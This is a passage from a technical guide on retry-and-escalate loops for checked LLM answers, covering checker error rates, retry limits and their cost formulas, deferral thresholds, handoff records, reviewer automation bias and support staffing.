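Claims rejected under only one or two settings were hallucinations 25% of the time, almost exactly the break-even rate. Ignoring these rejections would avoid more than half of the rewrites and leave the number of wrong answers about the same. This approach requires three extra searches and three extra verdicts per claim.

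Masimov and colleagues also recommend running the whole system three times. A single run caught 36–41% of the known hallucinations, and three runs together caught 71–80%, at under two cents per run. But each run started with a new first answer, so some hallucinations that a run didn't catch may never have appeared in its answer. Checking one fixed answer three times would probably catch fewer.

### Letting the model contest a rejection

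A corrective note normally tells the model to change its answer. It could also allow the model to keep a claim if the model can quote a supporting sentence from the evidence. For example, the model could support "two weeks" by quoting "Request your refund within 14 days," but it would have nothing to quote for "30 days".

The cardiology audit contains a hint that this could work. GPT-5.4 left 15 distinct claims unchanged despite the checker's objections. Twelve of those objections were false alarms, and only one of the claims was a hallucination. The sample is small, and nobody had invited the model to object, but the result suggests that noting which claims a model leaves unchanged can help identify false alarms.

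In a related test, Huang and Zhang placed written workings in the conversation before disputing an answer. When the workings were complete and correct, their objections made Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 4–6 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer, compared with 17–32 points when the conversation contained just the result. This effect was uncertain on new problems. Workings that contained an error also made the model less likely to abandon the wrong answer they led to, at least when the user disputed it without stating another.

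The software should therefore not accept the model's defence without checking it. It can first apply the word-for-word quotation test, which takes almost no compute. But the "ten working days" answer would pass that test, so a second checker should then judge whether the quoted sentence supports the claim, without seeing the first checker's objection. This adds two model calls, one to produce the defence and one to judge it, but only for rejected answers.

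## How many retries should be allowed?

Each retry is another chance for the model to answer correctly, but also for the checker to accept a wrong answer. Raising the limit therefore sends fewer cases to people and releases more answers, both right and wrong. The best limit depends on how often later attempts are right, how often the checker misses an error, and how the harm from an error compares with the value of a person's time.

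### Misses set a ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that an imperfect checker limits how much retries can improve accuracy. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of coding problems. The short tests supplied with each problem acted as the checker, and a much larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct. Retrying doesn't make the short tests stricter, so accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. For many weaker models, this limit was below the accuracy of GPT-4o's first attempt, so even unlimited retries could not have matched that accuracy.

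Those models are old now, and programs are not grounded answers, but the ceiling applies to any checker that misses errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for it. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability $p$, and the checker accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
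|---|---|
| The system releases a correct answer | $a = tp$ |
| The system releases a wrong answer | $f(1-p)$ |
| The checker rejects the answer | $1-s$, where $s = a + f(1-p)$ |

The system releases a correct answer at attempt $n$ only if the checker has rejected the first $n-1$ answers, which has probability $a(1-s)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over $N$ attempts gives

$$P(\text{correct answer released}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

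As $N$ grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the expression approaches its ceiling, $a/s$. The chance of releasing a wrong answer follows the same formula with $f(1-p)$ in place of $a$, so it also rises with every retry.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) independently derived the same ceiling in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* and showed that a loop with no retry limit takes $1/s$ attempts on average.

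### An easier question and a harder one

Suppose a checker has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, and the model answers one question correctly 70% of the time and a harder one 10% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Easier: correct / wrong / escalated | Harder: correct / wrong / escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% / 6.0% / 31.0% | 9.0% / 18.0% / 73.0% |
| 2 | 82.5% / 7.9% / 9.6% | 15.6% / 31.1% / 53.3% |
| 3 | 88.6% / 8.4% / 3.0% | 20.4% / 40.7% / 38.9% |
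| 5 | 91.0% / 8.7% / 0.3% | 26.4% / 52.8% / 20.7% |
| No limit | 91.3% / 8.7% / 0% | 33.3% / 66.7% / 0% |

Two retries are worthwhile for the easier question, where they add 25.6 points of correct answers and 2.4 points of wrong ones. For the harder question, they add twice as many wrong answers as correct ones.

Many real checkers miss more than a fifth of errors, including two of the GauntletScore models, which each missed about a third. Iyengar found that eight language models checking answers to maths problems accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, three attempts at the harder question would release a wrong answer 76% of the time.

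Letting a model check its own answers can be worse still. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. After five rounds of feedback, they had corrected only 1.5–5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, so no retry limit can fix a loop with such a checker.

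A second check might be a better use of the money than a second retry. If two checkers with the example's rates made independent mistakes and both had to accept an answer, $t$ would fall to 0.81 and $f$ to 0.04. With three attempts at the harder question, the system would then release a wrong answer 9.6% of the time instead of 40.7%, and a correct answer slightly more often (21.6%). But real checkers tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's maths data, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference there, but on GPQA's science questions it raised the share of correct answers released by 1 to 5 points.

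### Who is left after a rejection

A live system can't identify the hard questions in advance, but each rejection is evidence that a question is hard. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions are like the easier one and 200 are like the harder one.

| Attempt | Questions that reach it | Share that are hard | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | Wrong share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
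| 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 522 | 84 | 14% |
| 2 | 394 | 37% | 169 | 41 | 20% |
| 3 | 183 | 58% | 58 | 24 | 29% |
| 4 | 102 | 77% | 22 | 15 | 41% |
| 5 | 64 | 88% | 10 | 11 | 52% |

Hard questions were only a fifth of the original set, but they make up most of the questions that still fail after one retry. By the fifth attempt, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. This is because a much larger proportion of the answers being checked are wrong, while the checker is as accurate as before.

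Stroebl and colleagues built a similar model from measured values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Llama wrote a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The ordinary tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Given these rates, the chance that a task is hard rises from 42% before the first attempt to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. By the third attempt, the system is more likely to release a wrong program than a correct one.

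### When one more try is worth it

Let $k$ be the cost of an attempt, $L$ the cost of releasing a wrong answer, and $H$ the cost of handing the case to a person. Escalating now costs $H$. Trying once more, and escalating if that fails, costs on average

$$k + f(1-p)L + (1-s)H$$

This is less than $H$ when

$$k + f(1-p)L < sH$$

If we ignore $k$, one more try at the easier question is worthwhile if a released error costs less than 11.5 times as much as escalating to a person ($L < 11.5H$), since $0.69/0.06 = 11.5$. For the harder question, the limit is $0.27/0.18 = 1.5$ times.

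Few developers know $p$, $t$ and $f$ for their own system, but they don't need to. With $k$ left out, the rule becomes

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{s} < \frac{H}{L}$$

The left side is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A developer can estimate it for each attempt by having someone check separate samples of accepted first drafts, accepted first retries and so on. If about 20% are wrong, a sample of 200 gives that figure to within roughly 5.5 percentage points.

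Suppose an employee's time costs the headphone shop \$5 per case and a wrong answer costs it \$20 on average, so $H/L$ is 25%. In the mix of 1,000 questions, 20% of the answers released by the first retry are wrong, so that retry is worth making. At the second retry the figure is 29%, so the shop should escalate instead. The best limit changes quickly with the cost of an error:

| Cost of a released error | Best policy for the mix of 1,000 questions |
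|---|---|
| $3H$ | Two retries |
| $4H$ | One retry |
| $6H$ | Check the first draft, but never retry |
| $8H$ | Send every question to a person, or get a better checker |

The share of answers that are wrong rises with each retry, so once a retry isn't worth making, no later one is either. If all questions were equally hard, the share would stay constant, and the rule would allow either no attempts or an unlimited number. A limit of one or two makes sense only because questions differ in difficulty and each rejection is evidence that the question is hard.

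Stroebl and colleagues ran a similar calculation on real programs. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost points, and giving up earned nothing. With a penalty of four points, which corresponds to $L = 5H$, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all.

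The price of an attempt rarely determines how many retries to allow. A full run of the cardiology loop cost less than two cents, and adding two cents per attempt to the shop's figures lowers the threshold for the easier question only from $11.5H$ to $11.4H$. The customer's time may matter more. The Advanced Photon Source's assistant typically took between 50 and 150 seconds per question, which would feel slow in a support chat. Waiting for a person also takes time, so $H$ should include that delay, along with wages and the cost of any mistakes the person makes.

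### Retries are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt at a question has the same chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went. It also needs a separate $p$ for each question, because using an average greatly overstates how much retries help. Iyengar shows this with 128 maths problems, which Llama 3 8B solved 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

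A corrective note can raise or lower the chance that a retry succeeds. If a good note raises the chance on the harder question from 10% to 40%, the highest acceptable cost of an error rises from $1.5H$ to $4H$, and a retry that looked wasteful becomes reasonable. If a mistaken note, or the rejected draft itself, lowers the chance on the easier question from 70% to 30%, the highest acceptable cost falls from $11.5H$ to $2.9H$. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell over successive rounds of refining its own solutions, while taking a majority vote over independent attempts raised it.

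The checker's verdicts are also correlated across retries. If it wrongly rejects "two weeks" once, it will probably do so again, so the false alarm can continue until the retry limit. Notes can also raise $f$ by prompting the model to give vaguer answers that pass.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, tries to capture the effect of leaving failed attempts in the conversation. The formula uses one success rate, $p_0$, for the first attempt and another, $p_1$, for every later one:

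$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

A coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had independently had a 76.1% chance of success, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula matches the actual result if the chance of success on each retry, $p_1$, is only 11.3%. Yang attributes this drop to each failed attempt contaminating the next.

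The match is weak evidence for that explanation, because a formula with one adjustable number was bound to fit a single result. The drop could also have occurred because the remaining tasks were harder, as Yang's own comparison data suggest. Two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started each attempt afresh, with no failed work in view. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, and OpenHands solved 26.8% and 44.1%. Yang's formula would put their later success rates at about 7%, even though nothing had contaminated those attempts. Clearing the conversation may still help, but the predicted gain of 21% for Verdent assumes that fresh attempts are independent, and these two agents' attempts clearly weren't.

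### What measured curves look like

*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) tested an agent that had up to five attempts to edit or analyse a photograph. The test covered ten kinds of task, such as blurring the smallest object, with 200 images for each. Google's Gemini planned the steps, conventional programs carried them out, and a second copy of Gemini judged the result. After a rejection, the planner received its previous plan and the reason for the failure.

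| Attempts | Tasks passed so far | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 70% | 86% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 79% | 99% |

About 21% of the tasks that reached a second attempt passed on that attempt. The pass rate, again counting only tasks that reached the attempt, fell to about 17% on the third and about 8% on both the fourth and fifth. Dixit found that the planner mostly reworded its previous plan instead of changing it, which would explain why the specific feedback helped so little.

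This curve can't fall, because the loop never rechecks an accepted task. It measures what the second Gemini accepted, so some of the later gains may be errors it missed. The paper's figures also don't quite agree. A rise from 62% to 79% means that 45% of the failed tasks eventually passed, but Dixit reports a correction rate of 25–33%. The levelling off is believable, but the exact percentages are less so.

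Other loops also made most of their gains in the early rounds. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes a system for correcting hallucinations about images, 60% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first round. KG-Guard made most of its gains at the first refinement, and self-correction brought little further improvement after a round or two. The cardiology loop allowed three corrections but used an average of 1.30. At the Advanced Photon Source, Sainju and colleagues found no measurable benefit from any number of rounds up to five.

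The same number of retries can help in one system and do serious damage in another. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-3B revise its answers to grade-school maths problems five times, whether or not the checker had accepted them. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 87.5% in a favourable setup, but fell from 70.0% to 11.6% in one with a deliberately mismatched prompt.

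Their alternative, VRR-Stop, collects eight verdicts from the checker on each answer and uses them to estimate the probability that the answer is right. It revises only while that probability is below $c/(c+g)$, where $c$ and $g$ are the fixing and spoiling rates from the model of self-correction. This threshold was 95% in the favourable setup and as low as 29% in an unfavourable one, so an answer with an estimated 60% chance of being right should be revised in the first setup but not in the second.

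In the setup where five forced revisions scored 11.6%, VRR-Stop scored 72.2%. Wu and colleagues emphasise this 60.6-point gap, but a fairer comparison is with keeping the first answer, which scored 70.0%. The 2.2-point difference could be chance. Stopping as soon as a majority of the eight verdicts accepted the answer, which is closer to what a retry-then-escalate policy does, scored 69.0%, so the loop had little if any benefit in this setup.

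VRR-Stop also needs a checker that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With Llama 3 8B as the checker, $t$ was only 0.03 higher than $f$, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. A simpler rule kept the earlier answer unless the new one received at least five more favourable verdicts out of eight, and it held accuracy at 79.3%. A developer whose checker accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate should turn off retries.

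### One retry, unless something changes

The toolkits described earlier allow between one and three retries by default, or suggest up to five iterations. For answers checked against a page, one retry is the best starting point because it captures most of the gain in the measured curves. The remaining cases are mostly ones that the model has difficulty with or the checker has judged wrongly. A second retry is reasonable when errors do little harm or when something about the attempt has changed. A third retry should require evidence from the developer's own cases, and someone should check the answers it releases.

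Raising the model's reasoning effort is one useful change to make on a retry. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with adjustable reasoning effort. Starting at the lowest setting and retrying once at the highest, only after a verified failure, solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. Part of the advantage comes from having two chances instead of one, and a real checker would miss some of the failures. But the two settings do solve somewhat different tasks. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort on a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight it had previously solved.

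Switching to another model helps less if both models fail on the same questions. Iyengar found that splitting the attempts between Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B raised the share of maths problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if the models' failures were independent.

The retry limit can also depend on the kind of failure. If a program can test the format of a reply exactly, $f$ is zero for format errors, and a retry adds only delay and expense. Retrying after an unsupported claim is riskier because the model might make another one that the checker accepts.

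| Situation | Suggested retries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 2 or 3 | An exact test won't accept another badly formatted reply |
| Unsupported claim, with the answer in the prompt | 1 | A specific note may fix it, but later attempts are more often wrong |
| A new search finds the missing passage | 1 with the new passage | The model now has evidence that it lacked before |
| No source contains the answer | 1, only to request an abstention | Any specific answer would be a guess |
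| The same problem comes back | No more | The note isn't working, or the checker is wrong |
| A released error would be very costly | 0 | Even a small share of misses outweighs the saving |

These numbers are judgements based on the stopping rule and the measured curves. Nobody has tested this set of limits as a whole.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and calls fixed limits brittle. It recommends updating an estimate of the chance of success after each step and escalating when the estimate drops below a minimum, such as 90% for a medical agent or 50% for one that summarises text. The stopping rule shows what such a minimum should depend on. Ignoring $k$ and rearranging gives

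$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{f}{t}\left(\frac{L}{H}-1\right)$$

The table gives the lowest chance of success that justifies another attempt when $t = 0.9$.

| Cost of a released error | Checker misses 20% of errors | Checker misses 5% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| $2H$ | 18% | 5% |
| $5H$ | 47% | 18% |
| $10H$ | 67% | 33% |
| $20H$ | 81% | 51% |
| $50H$ | 92% | 73% |

The minimum therefore depends on the checker as well as the stakes. Estimating $p$ for a single question is the hard part. A developer can start by measuring how often the next attempt was right in past cases with the same kind of failure and the same number of rejections. Pooling all cases would hide the differences that make an adaptive limit useful. In the *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* experiments, even GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, had an error rate that varied too much between steps for one average to describe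 it.

Other adaptive methods focus on the compute each attempt uses. *BEACON* (2025) learns how the scores of a model's answers vary and stops when another answer is unlikely to improve the best score by enough to justify generating it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats the decision as a version of the Pandora's box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes containing unknown rewards and must decide when to stop. Both methods suit a system that is meant to return the highest-scoring answer and has reliable scores. In a retry-then-escalate policy, attempts take little compute and the score can be wrong, so the calculation must also include the harm from released errors.

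Finally, the loop needs a time limit, because three quick retries and one slow one can keep a customer waiting equally long. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) keeps separate budgets for retries, time and money, and charges failed attempts to them. A timeout, which shouldn't count as a retry, would still use up some of the time budget, because the customer has waited for it. In the pseudocode, the limit test would become:

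```
if retries >= limit_for(problem, cost_of_error):
    return escalate("retry limit reached")
if seconds_left < usual_retry_time:
    return escalate("out of time")
```

The second test stops the system from starting a retry it probably can't finish, so the person receives the case while the customer is still there.

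## When should a case go to a person, and with what information?

Most handoffs happen because the retries have run out, but some cases should reach a person sooner. If a customer writes "I want to talk to someone", a retry at best produces a better draft, and it keeps her waiting for the person she asked for.

### Six triggers

| Trigger | Retry first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | No | No draft can meet the request |
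| The topic is high-stakes | No | A single miss could cost far more than an employee's time |
| The sources lack the answer | Only to request an abstention | Any specific answer would be a guess |
| Two checkers disagree | Usually not | The rejection is often a false alarm |
| The same problem comes back | Not again | The note has already failed |
| No retries remain | Not again | Later attempts are more often wrong |

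The top two triggers depend on the customer's message, so the software can test for them before it asks the model for anything. In the pseudocode, these lines go above the loop:

```
if asks_for_person(question):
    return escalate("customer asked for a person")
if high_stakes(question):
    return escalate("high-stakes topic")
```

For the headphone shop, a high-stakes message might mention an overheating battery or a lawsuit. The test should run on every new message, because a customer who first asks about a refund may later report a burn.

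The right choice is less clear when the checkers disagree. In the earlier example of a thousand answers, the second checker accepted 61 answers that the first had rejected, and only about 14 of them (23%) were hallucinated. That is close to the break-even rate for rewriting, so a retry would gain little. The shop can release these answers when an error would do little harm and have an employee check the rest.

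Permanent technical failures, such as a missing permission, should skip the retry too.

### Division by Competence

In a pattern Handschuh and colleagues call "Division by Competence", formal rules decide every case they cover. When the rules return "unknown" or contradict each other, a model assesses the case before it goes to a person.

Their sample program handles three applications to a university programme. It already records one applicant as admitted and another as rejected, but has no decision for the third, Yara. The model reads her file and returns "likely", "unlikely" or "unclear" with a reason. An admissions officer then receives the case with that reason attached as a note, which does not determine the outcome. If the call to the model fails, the officer still gets the case, with a note that there is no assessment.

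When the same kind of case keeps coming back, someone turns the answer into a new rule, so a smaller share of cases needs a model. In the refund case, the company could similarly load the terms of sale into the assistant after the employee has looked up the 14-day deadline a few times.

Handschuh and colleagues insist that the gate for handing a case to a person "must never be the model's own confidence". They accept a logical "unknown", a conflict, or a precision measured for that model and task. They ran only one demonstration of the whole pattern and say that no measurement isolates its effect yet. They recommend that a proper test report the share of cases handed on, the accuracy of the cases the rules decide, and the cost per decided case.

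Other researchers do use confidence to decide which cases go to a person. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold. Learning to defer goes further by training the deferral rule on examples of human decisions, so that a case goes to a person when the person is likely to do better. The disagreement with Handschuh and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because a threshold set from labelled cases reflects measured precision, which they allow. They would object to assuming that a model is right 95% of the time because it reports 95% confidence.

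### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

Suppose the shop wants at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. Employees label 500 past answers as right or wrong, and each answer has a score from either the model or the checker. The software then tries thresholds, starting with the strictest.

| Minimum score | Answers that qualify | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
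| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% |

The last column allows for luck. If $n$ answers qualify and $k$ of them are wrong, the upper limit $U$ is the error rate at which so few mistakes would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The software lowers the threshold until $U$ exceeds the target, then keeps the last threshold that passed. Here that is 0.90, so the shop releases 40% of the answers and escalates the rest. A developer who looked only at the observed error rate would have picked 0.70 and released twice as many answers, with no assurance that the true error rate is below 5%.

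Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used this procedure in *Trust or Escalate* for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. If a model's confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and no person took over in the experiments. For summaries, the target was 90% agreement with the human majority, and 500 labelled cases were used to set the thresholds. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target in 90.8% of runs, in line with the guaranteed 90%. GPT-4-turbo, with a threshold based only on the observed agreement rate, met it in 47.5%. However, the method judged only 55.7% of the cases.

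Jung and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence was a poor score. For GPT-4-turbo on one test, it differed from the actual rate of agreement by 21.5 percentage points on average. They instead prompted the model to imitate several different human annotators and used the level of agreement among the imitations as the score, which cut the gap to 9.5 points. This supports Handschuh and colleagues' objection to relying on a model's stated confidence, but it doesn't support an objection to using scores in general.

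The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on the output of some chatbots and applying them to others, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. A shop that changes its refund policy faces a bigger shift and should label new cases. The guarantee also covers the released answers as a group, so the error rate on one kind of question can be much higher.

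Thresholds were much less reliable in Shen (2026), *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen tested eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions that attract common misconceptions, with 200 labelled questions for each. Of the 22 combinations of model and task, three qualified for a 20% error limit and none for a 10% limit. When Shen applied the thresholds from the science questions to the misconception questions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by between 1 and 31 percentage points.

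Part of the problem was sample size. A model that is wrong 8% of the time needs about 600 labelled answers for an even chance of passing a 10% test. The confidence scores were also weak. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Shen proves that rescaling such scores can't help, because it leaves the answers in the same order. Right and wrong answers that both scored 90 would still have equal scores after rescaling.

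Newer work lets the threshold depend on how busy people are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, show that the cheapest policy escalates an answer when its estimated accuracy is below

$$\tau(b)=1-\frac{M(b)}{L}$$

where $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $M(b)$ is the cost of adding a case to a queue that already holds $b$. This is the earlier cost rule for escalation with the queue included. If a wrong answer costs the shop \$20 and a handoff costs \$5, the threshold is 75%. If a long queue raises the cost of a handoff to \$12, it falls to 40%, so the assistant releases shakier answers at busy times. For safety questions, the shop should keep the threshold fixed and hire more people.

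Saketos and colleagues' algorithm learns while it runs. For each confidence level, it keeps a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero, and favours escalation until employees' reviews raise it. The pessimism matters because the system learns whether an answer was right only when it escalates. An algorithm that became too optimistic about a confidence level would stop escalating those answers and never find out. (The model assumes that the experts are always right.)

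A retry loop needs separate thresholds for first drafts and retries, since an accepted retry is more likely to be wrong than an accepted first draft.

### The handoff record

The employee who takes over needs enough to answer without asking the customer to start again. For the refund case, the record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "How long do I have to request a refund?", with the order number and the conversation so far |
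| Reason for the handoff | Retry limit reached |
| Sources | The refund page, with its version and date, and a list of what the assistant could search |
| Attempts | Both answers, with the corrective note between them |
| Disputed claims | "Within 30 days of purchase"; "within ten working days" |
| Checker's reasons | The page gives no deadline for requests; the ten days are for paying refunds |
| What the customer knows | That a colleague is looking into it; nobody has given her a deadline |

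The list of searchable documents is easy to forget, but in the refund case it is the most useful item because it shows that nobody loaded the terms of sale. Without it, the employee might reread the refund page and conclude that no deadline exists.

The last row matters when the assistant answered several questions before the handoff. The employee should see and correct any miss in those answers. The customer should also get a plain message that leaves out both rejected numbers, such as "I couldn't confirm the deadline, so I've asked a colleague to check."

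The legal compliance agent has a model write a summary and set a priority. A summary can save time on a long case, but it can also contain hallucinations, so the original answers and sources should be one click away.

When the employee closes the case, she should record the right answer, where she found it and what went wrong. If the rejected answer turns out to be correct, her record provides a labelled example of a false alarm. AWS recommends logging the number of retries, the strategy used and the outcome. These logs show which kinds of failure retries fix.

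### Should the employee see the draft?

A draft can save typing, but it can also lead the employee into the same mistake. Most of the evidence comes from doctors.

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four of the replies contained serious errors, including one that described a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty replies without any edits. Only one physician caught all four errors, yet 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI.

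Experience protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
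|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A model's errors can still mislead trained reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given sound advice.

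People catch some hallucinations. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one hallucination, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in. One error is weak evidence of how often people catch hallucinations, and an invented splint may be easier to spot than an outdated vaccination rule.

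People seem to catch fewer errors when checking is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise finds that people defer more as verification gets harder, and that explanations don't reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. A link that opens the refund page at the disputed sentence therefore probably helps a reviewer more than a paragraph about why the checker objected.

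These findings may not fully apply to escalations, because the doctors saw drafts that looked finished and were usually right, whereas the employee sees drafts that the checker has rejected. She may be less inclined to copy "30 days", but more inclined to trust the checker's objections. In the cardiology audit, 39% of the checker's rejections were mistaken, so an employee who trusts the objections could change a right answer to a wrong one, as a model does, though none of these experiments tested this.

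Having the employee decide before she sees the AI's recommendation works against both biases. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they work in this order. For a short question, the screen can show the question and the sources first, then reveal the drafts and the checker's reasons after she has written her answer. If her answer differs from a draft, she checks why. For a long answer with one disputed claim, writing from scratch takes too long, so the screen should show the draft with that claim marked and the relevant passage beside it.

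A warning about the particular case may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's average benchmark accuracy, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

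### How many people does it take?

With one retry, the earlier mix of easy and hard questions sends 183 of every 1,000 to a person. A shop with about 4,650 questions a day would escalate 850. At four minutes each, that is

$$850\times 4 = 3{,}400\ \text{minutes} \approx 57\ \text{hours}$$

or seven full eight-hour shifts. Seven people can't quite do it, though. Working without a pause, they would finish 840 cases, and ten customers would still be waiting at closing time.

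Cases also arrive in clumps. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use for staffing, estimates the wait when cases arrive at random and some take longer than others:

| People at their desks | Customers who have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Nearly all | Grows through the day |
| 8 | 66% | 2.9 minutes |
| 9 | 40% | 50 seconds |
| 10 | 23% | 20 seconds |

Nine staffed desks looks like a reasonable minimum. If each employee spends 6.5 hours of a shift on cases, keeping those desks staffed takes about eleven people. The table is also based on cases arriving at the same average rate all day. If twice as many arrived in an hour, it would take at least 15 people to keep up.

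The four minutes per case deserve as much scrutiny as the 850 cases, because each extra minute per case adds 14 hours of work a day. AI drafts don't necessarily save time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which access to AI drafts increased doctors' reading time but didn't change their reply time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves.

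A second retry would cut the handoffs to about 475 a day and save 25 hours. It would also release about 110 more wrong answers every day, which a manager who looks only at the queue would miss.

### What overload does to review

When the queue of escalated cases grows, employees can work faster, let customers wait or check less. The last is the hardest to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear down people's scrutiny until they review by reflex, long before any particular failure exposes the problem.

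Escalating more cases can make the whole system less accurate if it overloads the reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of cases and less reliable after that. Past some point, sending the reviewer more cases let more errors through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show where that point lies for real reviewers.

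*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a sense of what hurried checking misses. In this experiment, an AI reviewer (Claude Sonnet 5.5) had a fixed number of source lookups to check drafts that each contained one planted wrong figure.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

People may follow a different curve, but they can't confirm a deadline without opening the page either.

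*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, splitting long oversight duties into shifts, assigning reviews to people with the right expertise, and dropping targets that reward volume. For example, a target of 15 cases an hour would turn the four-minute average into a maximum, but difficult cases need longer.

If there still isn't time for everything, the order of the queue matters. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue against simply putting the most suspicious answers on top. They rank by

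$$\text{review value}=\frac{r\,c\,h}{q}$$

where $r$ is the risk that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how readily someone could fix it, $h$ is the harm it would do and $q$ is the cost of reviewing it. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value put almost the same number of wrong answers in front of the reviewer, but about 43 of them were fixable in the first case and 102 in the second.

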